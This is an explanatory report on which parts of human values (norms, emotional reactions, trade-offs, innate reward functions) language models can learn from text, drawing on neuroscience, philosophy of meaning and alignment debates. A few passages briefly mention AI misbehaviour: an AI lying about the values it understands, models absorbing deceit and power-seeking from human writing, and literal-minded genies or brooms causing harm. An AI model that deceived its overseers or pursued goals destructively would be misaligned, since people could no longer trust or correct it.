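# Which Parts of Human Values Language Models Can Learn from Text

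## What value information is and how language models learn from text

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their knowledge by learning to predict, word by word, a very large body of text that people wrote. Some of what people care about comes from their culture, which writing conveys. Some of it comes from innate drives that genes specify, such as hunger, the avoidance of pain and the wish to be liked. People write constantly about being hungry or lonely, but nobody has written down the genetic specification of the drives behind those feelings. So anyone who hopes to give an AI system human values by training it on human text has to ask which parts of those values the text contains. In this report, *value information* means whatever one would need to know to predict or reproduce what people care about, and how much.

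### Four components in one case

A man walks up to the front desk of a hotel and puts a wallet on the counter. He says that he found it around the corner and is in a hurry, then leaves without giving his name or asking for a receipt. The wallet is a transparent card case, so the receptionist can see a key, a grocery list, three business cards with an email address, and some cash. She can write to the owner or keep the money.

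Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019), staged this scene 17,303 times at hotels, banks, museums, post offices and police stations in 40 countries. They found that people were more likely to contact the owner when they stood to gain more by keeping the wallet. Overall, 40 percent of recipients contacted the owner when the wallet held no money, and 51 percent did when it held the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where the team also tested $94.15, the share rose from 46 percent with no money to 61 percent with $13.45 and 72 percent with $94.15.

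Suppose the receptionist writes to the owner. To predict this, or to build a machine that would do the same for the same reasons, you would need four kinds of value information.

Value information includes shared norms and evaluative concepts. The receptionist and the people around her believe that lost property should be returned, and they use words such as "honest" and "thief" to judge each other by that rule.

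Value information includes typical emotional reactions. Many people feel uneasy at the thought of pocketing the cash in a lost wallet, and they may feel some sympathy for a stranger locked out of his house. Cohn and colleagues measured something close to these reactions in a survey that asked people how much keeping the wallet would feel like stealing, on a scale from 0 to 10. The ratings rose with the amount of money but did not reliably change when the key was missing.

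Value information also includes the trade-offs people make in their behavior, such as how much honesty they choose and what they give up for it. The return rates are one example. Another is the effect of the key, which is valuable to the owner but not to the receptionist, and which raised the return rate by 9.2 percentage points. Trade-offs belong in a separate category because people who know a norm well can still misjudge the trade-offs others make. When Cohn and colleagues asked 299 members of the public to forecast the American results, with a cash bonus for accuracy, the average forecast fell from 73 percent with no money to 55 percent with the large sum, while the actual rate rose. A panel of 279 academic economists made somewhat better forecasts but also expected no increase.

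The last component is the innate reward function, together with the learning process that produces the other three. A reward function is a rule that drives learning by scoring states or actions as good or bad. In the brain, the innate drives play this part. A newborn has no concept of theft, so we need an explanation of how the thought of being a thief became unpleasant to the receptionist. An essay in the magazine Asterisk discusses a parallel case, in which a scientist feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague he admires. The concept "scientist" cannot be innate either. The essay presents a theory by the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, in which a fixed set of innate signals trains a learning system, and concepts the system has learned then come to trigger those signals. Byrnes also assigns the innate part to particular regions of the brain. The theory is, in the essay's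 words, "far from validated in its details". It is less controversial that people start with some built-in rewards, including food, warmth, play and company, and learn the rest.

This component generates the others. National return rates in the wallet experiment ran from 14 to 76 percent. If people in those countries share roughly the same innate drives, as seems likely, then much of the spread comes from what they learned and the circumstances they faced. Someone who understood the drives and the learning process could in principle work out how the same receptionist would have turned out in another country, whereas her norms, reactions and trade-offs describe only how she did turn out.

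This report calls these components *norms*, *reactions*, *trade-offs* and *reward function*. Most disagreements over what a model can learn about values from text concern one of them.

The meaning of "innate" is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) traces the dispute to Darwin's time. William James listed about forty human instincts in 1890, and other psychologists' lists over the next decades had anywhere from two entries to 110. Philosophers have since proposed to define an innate trait as one that genes encode, one that develops the same way whatever the environment, one whose development resists disturbance, or a disposition that the environment triggers. Each definition has known faults, and some authors would drop the distinction between innate and acquired traits altogether. Northcott and Piccinini's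 *Conceived This Way* instead defines a trait as innate to the degree that factors inside the organism at its origin cause it. By this definition, hunger is near the most innate end of the scale and a hotel's lost-property rule is near the least innate end. The dislike of seeing oneself as a thief is somewhere between them, since it requires an idea of property, which people learn, and probably also a sensitivity to other people's opinion, which may need less teaching. The claim that text leaves out "the innate part" of human values is easiest to assess for traits like hunger and becomes harder to state for less innate traits.

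### Predicting the next word

Developers call the first stage of training *pretraining*. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe the procedure in detail. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model receives the beginning of a passage, say "So long and thanks for", and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In their illustration "all" gets 0.44, "the" gets 0.33 and "your" gets 0.15. The training program then looks up the token that really follows in the text and computes a penalty, the *loss*, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. If the true token is "all", the loss is 0.82 (with natural logarithms). If it is "your", the loss is 1.90. The program adds the true token to the passage, whatever the model predicted, and repeats the step for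 the following one. For a passage of *T* tokens the loss is the average:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here *w*ₜ is the token at position *t*, and θ stands for the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. After each batch of text, a method called gradient descent shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) calls next-token prediction "the fundamental training objective of modern LLMs". The loss measures only how well the model predicts what the writer put next, and nobody labels the sentences as true, kind or shameful.

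That standard can still force a model to take account of feelings. Suppose a model must predict the last word of "Tom had kept the wallet, and when its owner thanked him for searching so hard, he felt ashamed." The words just before it, "he felt", would fit "pleased" or "tired" equally well. If "kept", near the beginning, were changed to "returned", "pleased" would be the better guess. A model that used only the last few words would give the same probabilities in both versions. It might give "ashamed" a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 2.30, while a model that connects keeping the wallet, undeserved thanks and shame might give it 0.5, for a loss of 0.69. (The probabilities are invented.) Gradient descent favors weights that lower the loss, and over billions of sentences about people, many of those weights will have to do with what people feel and want.

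Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, make the same argument using a customer whose next sentence depends on whether he is frustrated or satisfied. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give an actual example from a version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had undergone only pretraining. In the story, Linda wants her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he has secretly been after for months. In the model's continuation, David writes her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of what each of them wants and of what Linda does not know.

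The formula also implies that learning a fact about people lowers the loss only to the extent that the fact changes which words they write. Shame at undeserved thanks changes the words in many novels, letters and forum posts. It is much less clear how much the reward function affects what people write.

What models can learn about values also depends on where the text comes from and who wrote it. Jurafsky and Martin describe several public collections of training text. C4, with 156 billion tokens of English from the web, seems to consist largely of patents, Wikipedia and news, which contain little about the feelings of people such as hotel receptionists. Other collections add books, film subtitles, chat and social media, which contain more. Authors from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of the text. Developers also filter it. C4's developers removed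 sentences that contained words from a list of offensive terms, and many developers run classifiers that try to detect toxic text. Models trained on text filtered in this way are somewhat less toxic but also worse at recognizing toxicity, so filtering seems to remove some knowledge of bad conduct along with the examples of it.

### From base model to assistant

A model that has only been pretrained is called a *base model*. It continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It named George W. Bush, went on to name the governor of Florida, and then drifted through an executive order and an online gambling law to the rights of plant breeders, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3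 405B, a model with further training, answered the same prompt with two sentences on Bush and his terms of office.

Lambert divides this further training, called *post-training*, into three methods. In instruction tuning, the model keeps predicting tokens, but the text now consists of requests with good responses. In preference tuning, people compare responses and mark the better one. Developers typically train a second model, called a reward model, on those choices, then adjust the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The third method scores responses on tasks where a program can check the result.

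The last two methods usually rely on *reinforcement learning*, which makes actions more likely when reward follows them. Pretraining treats the writer's next token as the right answer and every other token as wrong, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces a whole response and receives a score for it, and there doesn't have to be a single right answer. The stages can overlap, and *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* proposes applying reinforcement learning to ordinary unlabeled text, using the real next segment of the text as the standard.

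A reward model summarizes which responses raters preferred. Those preferences reflect the raters' norms, reactions and trade-offs, so some of this value information passes into the reward model and from there into the assistant. Despite the similar name, the reward model is not a copy of the innate reward function that helped form the raters. It scores written responses and does not describe how a child comes to care what her friends think of her.

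### Predicting, acting out and being moved

Value information can be present in a model in different ways. A con artist may accurately predict his victim's guilt without feeling any himself, and an actor can play a guilty man every night for a year. Neither is motivated by guilt, unlike a receptionist who writes to a stranger because she can't stand to keep his money.

A model *predicts* with value information when it correctly predicts what people will say, feel or do, such as the share of lost wallets they will return. It *acts out* value information when it produces the words or actions of someone who has the values, such as an honest receptionist's lines in a story. It is *moved* by value information when that information governs the model's own choices, including when nobody has asked it to play a part. "Moved" here refers to control over choices and leaves open whether the model feels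 anything.

Pretraining trains a model to predict text. Acting out a character then takes little extra work, because a model that assigns probabilities to the next word can also draw a word from them, append it and repeat. But predicting a thief's story well lowers the loss as much as predicting an honest woman's story equally well. A good base model will therefore continue either story, and its skill with the honest woman's is not evidence that honesty guides the model's own behavior.

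The question is harder for an assistant. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, from the many a model learned to simulate in pretraining. They think it is sensible to ascribe goals and values to that character, as one does with Linda and David, but fraught to ascribe them to the underlying model. On this view, an assistant that insists on returning a wallet is very consistently acting out a scrupulous character.

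An experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues shows that a model's internal representations of emotions influence its preferences as well as describing feelings. The researchers had the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing 171 different emotions, and extracted a pattern for each emotion from the model's internal activations on those stories. They also had the model choose between pairs of activities from a list of 64, and converted the choices into ratings like those used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone had a rating of 2465, while helping to defraud elderly people of their savings had a rating of 583. Adding the "blissful" pattern to the model's activations while it processed an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303.

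So representations of emotion concepts can change which options the assistant says it prefers, which is at least part of what being moved would require. A model that works out how a blissful or a hostile character would answer would be expected to show the same effect. The researchers do not claim that the model feels emotion, and whether results like this one amount to being moved is still disputed. The answer makes no difference to the wallet's owner as long as the assistant keeps to its character. It would start to matter if something in the situation, such as a strange instruction or a long run of dishonest examples, made a less scrupulous character the more likely continuation.

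## The case that text leaves out the innate part of human values

When the receptionist in the wallet experiment thinks about keeping the cash, the thought bothers her. Her upbringing explains why this thought bothers her, but not why anything can bother her at all. On the view that text leaves out the innate part of human values, she can be bothered because her genes specify a reward function, which a model could not acquire from any amount of reading.

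The argument has four premises. The first two are that human motivation rests on innate circuits and that writers do not describe those circuits. If both are true, the text lacks a description of the reward function. The other two premises respond to the objection that a model could infer this function from everything people write about how they feel. The third is that a learner can't tell what feelings are from the words for them alone. The fourth is that feelings are partly the regulation of a living body, which a language model doesn't have.

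### How an innate circuit could recognize an insult

Steven Byrnes, who theorizes that innate signals train a learning system, has tried to identify the circuits involved. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026), he divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex and the striatum, starts out random and acquires everything a person comes to know. The steering part, which includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem, follows rules that genes specify and contains the reward function. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes summarizes that function as pain being bad, eating when hungry being good, "and dozens of other things". Some of these are social, and he thinks that compassion, friendship, spite, norm-following and the sense of justice all develop from them.

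*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2022) uses hunger as a model for other innate drives. A group of neurons in the hypothalamus responds to undernourishment by producing the sensation of hunger, rewarding the cortex for getting food, and lowering fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes expects similar circuits behind social motives such as the wish to be liked or admired. He points out that children crave admiration from an early age, even when it gets them nothing. He would rather hear that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure official does, even if the official could do more for his career. The wish to be liked or admired seems to exist in every culture, but its strength varies and some psychopaths seem to lack it. He finds this pattern more typical of innate drives than of learned strategies.

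These are everyday observations, and the one about variation is weak, because clearly learned tastes, such as a love of opera, also vary a lot. Animal research gives better evidence. According to Asterisk, Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive the mouse to seek company. Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, which is what we would expect if most of the specific instructions that evolved for the brain are there. A loneliness circuit in mice makes a similar one in humans likely, but it is much weaker evidence that people innately mind being insulted.

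Suppose an acquaintance called Rita makes a remark about politics that implies she thinks you are stupid, and it stings. Your ideas of Rita, politics and implied meaning are patterns that the learning part of your brain built up over your lifetime, and they have no labels that the steering part could use. Genes can't have wired the right neurons to the sting, because the genome couldn't determine in advance which neurons would come to represent Rita. Learning alone doesn't explain much either, because the brain would need some signal that shows when it has got the connection right.

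Byrnes describes a possible answer in the 2024 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he revised in November 2025. Crude innate detectors in the brainstem respond to faces, voices and the way people move, and switch on a signal that means roughly "another person". Predictors in the learning part of the brain learn which thoughts tend to come with a given innate reaction, which is why someone with a fear of spiders gets nervous when told there is one behind her. One of these predictors has learned from your own displeasure. When the person signal switches on, your attention leaves your own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second, so any idea of displeasure active in your cortex at that moment is probably about the other person, but the predictor still responds to it.

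The steering part now has two signals, one for a person and one for displeasure, which together amount to "this person is displeased". The circuit makes that unpleasant for you if you regard the person as a friend and pleasant if you regard her as an enemy, so it can produce both compassion and spite. The effect is stronger when more seems to be at stake. People who catch your eye or speak to you are usually thinking about you, so you end up caring in particular about what they feel toward *you*. Rita's contempt therefore hurts, even though the steering part works with a small stock of bodily signals, such as arousal, body temperature and goosebumps, and never handles the concept of an insult.

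Byrnes is confident about the division into two parts and about the detectors and predictors. He calls the specific social circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best", and he admits that one could respond to the puzzle by rejecting his model of the brain. But the argument about text requires only that genes build some rewards into people, including a few social ones, and that these rewards shape what people come to care about.

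### What writers leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers say as much as the listener needs and no more, so text is a poor guide to how common things are. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, give the example of four-legged dogs, which are much more common in the world than in print. Writers also leave out motives that readers share. A novelist who mentions that a character missed lunch and dinner doesn't add that going without food is unpleasant, because readers know this from their own hunger.

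That can't be the main reason the circuits are missing from text, however, since people do write about hunger and loneliness. They leave out the rule that determines how much pleasure or distress a bodily state and a situation produce, because they don't know it. Nobody discovers by introspection that the neurons behind hunger also lower fertility. So the argument is stronger if its premise is that writers report what the circuits produce but have no access to the circuits themselves.

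Byrnes, for example, used to think that the more we admire someone, the more we want that person to admire us. He now thinks this desire depends on how much feels at stake in dealing with the person, whether or not we admire them. The rules' predictions overlap because we often have a lot at stake with people we admire. Byrnes first settled on a rule he now rejects even though he has a human brain, had puzzled over social instincts since 2019 and could consult the research literature, and a model that has only the text has less evidence than he did.

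But part of his argument for the new rule is that it fits everyday experience better, and people write about everyday experience. Text therefore contains some evidence about the reward function even where it doesn't describe it. How much a learner could infer from that evidence is a separate question, and there are proofs that even complete records of behavior can be consistent with more than one reward function.

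Text does contain some description of the steering part of the brain. A model can learn what neuroscientists know about it from papers on the hypothalamus. But by Byrnes's count, the steering part contains hundreds of small groups of neurons, and researchers are still characterizing them one by one, so a model trained on their papers will have the same gaps in its knowledge.

### Words without the things they refer to

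To recover the reward function from what people write about shame or pain, a learner would need to know what those words refer to. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asked how the symbols inside a machine could have meaning for the machine itself, not just for the people who read its output. He compared this problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Someone who looks up the word for "shame" finds the words for "painful" and "disgrace", looks those up, and finds more words. Harnad proposed tying the most basic symbols to something that isn't a symbol, such as the patterns that objects produce in the senses.

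Harnad was criticizing an older kind of AI, which manipulates symbols by explicit rules. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) stresses that his argument was aimed only at such systems and that he thought the problem solvable. Language models, by contrast, learn, and they represent words as long lists of numbers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that many critics still think these models face a similar problem, because the numbers also come only from text and may have meaning only for an outside interpreter. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) applies this point to current systems and predicts problems wherever their outputs drive important decisions.

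The dictionary argument shows that defining pain in other words does not supply the feeling, but not that the words lack information about pain, such as when it occurs, which pains are worse and what people give up to avoid them. In *Language Writ Large*, Harnad (2024) still says that ChatGPT lacks any direct connection between its words and the senses, but he grants that it does much better than anyone would have expected. He guesses that very large amounts of language contain regularities that partly make up for the missing connection.

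Bender and Koller make the bolder claim that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning, which they define as the relation between an expression and what the speaker wants to get across, something outside language. In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns to predict B's replies. Then he cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. He can manage small talk. But when A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, he doesn't know what coconuts or ropes are, so he replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. When a bear chases A and she asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, he has nothing useful to tell her. Bender and Koller think more messages wouldn't help him, because people keep finding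 new things to say about "their constantly evolving inner and outer worlds".

This has held up poorly as a forecast of what text-trained systems could do. When Bender and Koller gave the bear question to GPT-2, a 2019 model, it generated "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice about bears, but they are not a pure test of the forecast, because most have had post-training and many were also trained on images.

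The story's implications for feelings are less clear. The octopus cuts the cable because he is lonely, a feeling the islanders presumably have too, and he may well have read their messages about it. If Bender and Koller are right, he could not learn from those messages which word names the feeling. That seems too strong, since the islanders probably write "lonely" when they have long been without company, and a clever octopus could notice that his own feeling comes in the same circumstances. A language model may be worse off than the octopus, because it may have no loneliness to match the word to.

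Children have feelings and hear other people name them. Bender and Koller cite experiments in which toddlers of 18 to 20 months learned a new word from someone attending to the same object as they were, but not from a speaker behind a screen. A child probably learns "hungry" similarly, from a parent who says it while the child is hungry, whereas text pairs the word only with other words.

Bender and Koller did allow for one exception. Program code often includes tests that state what a piece of code should output, and these give a learner a partial link between the code and what it does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how far such statements could take an ideal learner. Their learner may ask whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, and it always gets a true answer. It succeeds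 if it can give every expression a representation such that comparing representations always yields the right verdict:

$$[\![e \mid \kappa]\!] = [\![e' \mid \kappa]\!] \iff \delta(\mu(e), \mu(e') \mid \kappa)$$

On the left, the expressions *e* and *e*′ have the same value in the context κ. On the right, μ is the learner's representation of an expression, and δ is a procedure that compares two representations without making further queries.

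If every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as in simple arithmetic, the learner can succeed. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order until it reaches one with the same value as the expression, and uses that string's place in the order as the representation. "2+6" and "8" then get the same number. But Merrill and colleagues constructed a set of tiny programming languages in which the learner must fail. Each language contains a hidden number *m*, which may be infinite, and its programs check whether some visible number *n* is smaller than *m*. If the check comes out true for every *n* the learner tries up to 1,000, *m* could be infinite, or it could be 1,001. Whatever finite number of checks the learner makes before it fixes its representations, they will be wrong at a higher *n* for some language in the set.

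The theorem doesn't establish that the innate reward function is such a hidden number, something every writer has and no text states. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold there. They count a learner as successful only if it makes no errors. The proof also depends on *m* having no upper limit, and they note that if program length is limited, the learner can find what it needs in a few questions by repeatedly halving the range. A genome is finite, so there is a limit to how complex the reward function it specifies can be. But unlike their learner, a language model can't ask questions during pretraining and has to learn from whatever people happened to write.

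The limit of their positive result also applies to feelings. A learner that meets their standard knows that "terrified" and "scared out of her wits" mean the same thing, but that knowledge consists of two matching numbers and need not include anything like fear. Researchers still dispute whether this counts as understanding. *Understanding AI* (2024) argues that large amounts of text mirror the world closely enough to give models an elementary grasp of meaning. Potts, Icard and colleagues, in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), knew of no definitive reason why such models could never understand language, but found it far from obvious that they could.

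### Feelings and the regulation of the body

The remaining premise comes from the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio. To stay alive, a body has to keep its temperature, water, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits. Damasio argues that an emotion is primarily a set of changes in the body, such as a racing heart or a tight stomach, and that a feeling is the experience of the body's condition as it changes. Feelings are pleasant or unpleasant largely because they reflect how well the body is keeping itself alive. If he is right, "thirst" refers to the state of an organism that will die without water. The word appears many times in a language model's training text, but the model has no internal quantity that must stay within limits for it to survive.

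Damasio's clinical work suggests that people can know values without being moved by them. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), he described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that he thinks links situations to bodily reactions. One of them, whom he called Elliot, kept his intelligence and did well on tests of social and moral reasoning, yet made ruinous decisions about work and money. Patients with such damage didn't sweat more when they looked at disturbing pictures, as people usually do. Damasio concluded that bodily signals normally help people choose by marking some options as bad before they have thought them through.

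Other researchers dispute how much these signals contribute to decisions. Unlike a language model, the patients had also grown up with working bodies and drives. Damasio accepts that a feeling doesn't always need a bodily change such as a racing heart, because the brain can sometimes simulate one. A feeling does seem to need a brain that keeps track of a body, which is why some researchers want to give machines bodily needs of their own. If feelings do depend on such a brain, that counts against a model *having* human feelings but much less against a model predicting them, since Elliot could still reason about moral problems that no longer moved him.

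### What Byrnes grants about language models

Byrnes grants that pretrained models pick up human-like desires by imitation, without ever having received a reward for food or company. But he claims that the reward function underlying those desires in humans is still unknown. He has sketched one circuit that produces both compassion and the wish to be admired, and another that produces a wish to be feared. He regards these as part of a much larger collection of social instincts that nobody has yet worked out.

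If he is right, no one can currently check directly whether a model has inferred the human reward function from text, because no one has a specification of the function to compare against. An indirect test would be to ask the model how people would come to feel in circumstances nobody has written about, where repeating what earlier writers felt would give the wrong answer.

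## The case that text carries most of what matters

To return lost wallets, an AI has to know what honesty requires and how people will react. Text may supply enough of that knowledge without describing circuits in the hypothalamus, so the AI may not need to work out the human reward function.

People defend this view with three claims, each of which needs different evidence. The first is that people get most of their values from language and culture, so a model that learned only those values would miss little. The second is that innate drives affect almost everything people write, so a model can't predict text well without learning about them. The third and most practical is that a model's judgments of good and bad are accurate enough for engineers to use as a specification of human values, wherever those judgments came from.

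### Values from language and culture

Beren Millidge, who has a background in neuroscience and machine learning, argued in 2023 that human values are mostly concepts people learn through language. He draws on Byrnes and accepts that the brain has innate rewards, but disagrees with him about how much those rewards determine in adult life. In his account, the cortex learns to predict what a person will see and hear, much as a language model learns to predict text. An older part of the brain, the basal ganglia, learns which actions lead to rewards such as food and warmth.

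Rewards give a starving person very clear guidance about what to do. They give much less to someone who has food and a home, but she still has to decide how to spend her evening and whether to change jobs. Millidge thinks she then asks herself, in effect, what she *should* do, and answers using what her cortex has learned about how people around her use that word.

According to Millidge, concepts come to motivate people through association. A child hears "honest" together with "good", and adults praise her for being honest, so her brain learns to expect reward when the concept comes to mind. The expectation then spreads to other concepts she meets alongside it. Millidge thinks this is why political opinions come in bundles. Someone who likes one of a party's policies keeps hearing it mentioned with another and comes to like that one too, even if the two have no logical connection. The receptionist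 would dislike the thought of being a thief for a similar reason, because she has heard the word used alongside negative words all her life.

If this is right, a model that reads what people write learns values from much the same source as people do, and developers don't have to reproduce the circuits in the brainstem. Millidge sees an advantage in leaving them out, since innate rewards often pull people away from the values they profess. He warns that the account is speculative and almost certainly wrong in many of its details.

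The argument assumes that innate rewards have little influence once people are fed and warm, which is doubtful. One commenter on Millidge's post pointed out that evolution selected for reproducing as well as eating, so people probably evolved drives, such as seeking social status, that stay active in comfortable adults. Byrnes similarly put impressing one's friends in the same category as eating when hungry. Millidge accepted that gaining status is directly rewarding, but answered that people gain it by living up to the values of those around them, so the same drive might lead one person to give money away and another to buy a sports car.

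With that answer, much of his conclusion still holds, because text describes in detail what earns admiration among monks or stockbrokers. It contains less about how much money or friendship people will give up for admiration. The commenter also worried that the values people put into words are partly just the ones that spread well. An AI that learned only those values might serve a society's norms better than it served the people living under them.

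How much is missing also depends on how many innate drives there are. Byrnes attributes revenge to specific innate circuitry. Another critic thought that revenge is just what an angry person plans, so it requires only anger and the ability to plan. The critic also explained status seeking as one result of a general drive to gain control over one's surroundings. Byrnes is open to a single circuit producing revenge, pride and pleasure at other people's misfortunes, but he leans against it. If the critic is right, a model has fewer drives to infer from text, but each matters more.

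Byrnes conceded that he would probably agree with Millidge, and stop studying the hypothalamus, if he expected language models with more layers and more training on human feedback to lead to human-level AI. But he expected future systems to rely much more on reinforcement learning, including while in use. So they disagree partly about how developers will build AI, and evidence about text can't settle that part of the disagreement.

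The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett also gives language and culture a large part in emotion. In her theory of constructed emotion, a person has a general feeling called core affect, which varies in *valence* (how pleasant it is) and *arousal* (how intense it is). The brain then makes its best guess at what the feeling is, based on the situation and on emotion concepts it has learned. The theory rejects the older view that fear and anger are hard-wired reactions that the right kind of event sets off. *Using the theory of constructed emotion* explains that researchers still have no reliable way to identify a specific emotion from the brain, the face or the body. Although some dispute this, Barrett suspects researchers will never have one.

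*Feeling Like a Woman* describes how one person may interpret a bodily feeling as excitement while another, with a different history, interprets it as anxiety. According to *Putting Emotional Memories in Context*, the concepts behind these interpretations come from a person's own past and from other people. They also vary between cultures. *A two-tier model of abduction* mentions research that found people in East Asian cultures tend to express emotional distress more through bodily symptoms.

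If Barrett is right, people learn the difference between shame and guilt largely from others, and a model could learn much of it from text. But her theory only partly supports Millidge's side, because core affect comes from signals inside the body. In *The Theory of Constructed Emotion*, Barrett and her co-authors reject an attempt to limit their theory to feelings and let the older view explain bodily states. Edmund Rolls, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that Barrett does not base her theory on rewards and punishers. In his own theory, these produce emotions, which then give people goals to act on. On that account, the reward function is involved in every emotion.

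### Traces of drives in what people write

Roger Dearnaley thinks evolution explains much more about human values than Millidge does, yet he also expects models to learn those values from text. In *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, he says that people are evolved beings, concerned basically with what benefits them and their relatives. To predict human writing, from jointly edited encyclopedia articles to deliberately worthless forum posts, a model has to learn to simulate the processes that produced it. Dearnaley calls this *distilling* human intelligence into the model. He thinks the model picks up greed, laziness, deceit and power-seeking along with a deep understanding of ethics, so he wants developers to add a great deal of text about selfless AIs to the training data.

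Suppose a man writes to his old classmates about his new job. He will probably mention the title and leave out that he was the company's third choice. A model that has learned that people want others to think well of them can predict this omission, and similar ones in dating profiles and grant applications. Learning this lowers the model's prediction error a lot because it helps with so many kinds of text.

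Distillation normally means training one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher, to copy its abilities. Dearnaley notes in a footnote that he uses the word loosely. In the strict version, the student is also trained on the probabilities the teacher gave to the words it didn't choose. Human text lacks this information. A woman who writes "I'm happy for you" may have come close to writing something else, but the page shows only what she chose. Other people's letters partly make up for this by showing how often someone in her position writes something less kind, but they don't show how close she came to doing so.

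Some of the best evidence that text contains traces of hidden motives comes from a psychological test much older than language models. People write a story about an ambiguous picture, and experts score the story for the writer's need for power, achievement or affiliation (close, friendly relationships). Psychologists call these motives implicit because people are not conscious of them. According to *Need for Affiliation as a Motivational Add-On for Leadership Behaviors*, people don't hold these motives in the form of language, so they may be unable to put them into words.

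Schultheiss (2013), in *Are implicit motives revealed in mere words?*, used a computer to count words of various kinds in stories by German and American students. Some of the counts agreed with the motive scores that coders gave the same stories, but differed from what the students reported about their own motives. The counts also changed when researchers aroused a motive. *Stability of and Changes in Implicit Motives* reports that scores like these for the power motive are also linked to the release of testosterone and estradiol. So a motive can show up in people's writing even when they can't describe it.

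Language models can detect these traces. *Automatic implicit motive codings are at least as accurate as humans'* (2025) describes models trained to do the scoring. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, they reached .90 for achievement, .88 for affiliation and .92 for power, according to the *Supplemental Material for Automatic Implicit Motives Codings*. Single human raters in earlier papers averaged .81, .82 and .75. Models still miss some of what human coders see. The model in *Motivational Computing* (2026) had trouble with idioms, metaphors and less explicit passages.

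These results only partly support Dearnaley. The researchers trained the models specifically to find the three motives, so the results don't show that pretraining alone would have found them. Implicit motives are also partly learned, since they develop during childhood. And the test measures how motives differ between people, whereas people largely share the reward function. A model could become good at telling ambitious writers from unambitious ones without learning what makes success rewarding, and its predictions might then fail in unfamiliar situations.

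### A model as a specification of values

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, had changed the outlook for what AI safety researchers call *value identification*. This is the problem of specifying a function that rates how good any outcome is and matches human judgment closely enough to be safe to use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had illustrated the difficulty with a wish in which you ask a genie to get your mother away from the center of a burning building, and it throws her out. You would need to add that she must survive, then that she must not be badly burned, and it is hard to see where the list of conditions would end.

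Barnett pointed out that GPT-4, without the list, can judge a described outcome about as sensibly as an ordinary person. He thought it important that these judgments are available on request. An AI that merely understood human values might lie about them or stay silent, but developers can call GPT-4 from a program and use its answers to train another system. Barnett claimed only that people now had a workable function for an AI to care about, not that GPT-4 itself cares about human values. He thought MIRI had expected such a function to be hard to get.

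Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares replied that they had always expected a superintelligent AI to learn what people approve of, and that the hard part had always been making it act on that knowledge. Barnett answered that they had presented both tasks as hard. He cited a 2017 talk in which Soares called a scene from *Fantasia* pretty realistic for a fictional depiction of AI. In the scene, Mickey Mouse orders a broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room.

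A more important objection concerns how good the function has to be. Soares agreed that a model can work out what to do when a woman is in labor and her car has a flat tire. But he thought an extremely capable AI would need a target that remains good however hard the AI pursues it, and that answering moral dilemmas as well as a person does not provide one. Ordinary people can't name such a target directly either. His best guess was that developers should point the AI at whatever careful people would conclude after thinking it through. He would not substitute a language model's imitation of those people, because small flaws in how it reasons about values could add up to very different conclusions.

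Barnett thought Soares was underrating GPT-4, which could identify many finer points of morality. He also thought Yudkowsky had asked in his essay only for the judgments an ordinary person would make. But ordinary judgment has limits. In the wallet study, members of the public predicted the opposite of the money's actual effect, and a model that matched the average person exactly would make the same mistake.

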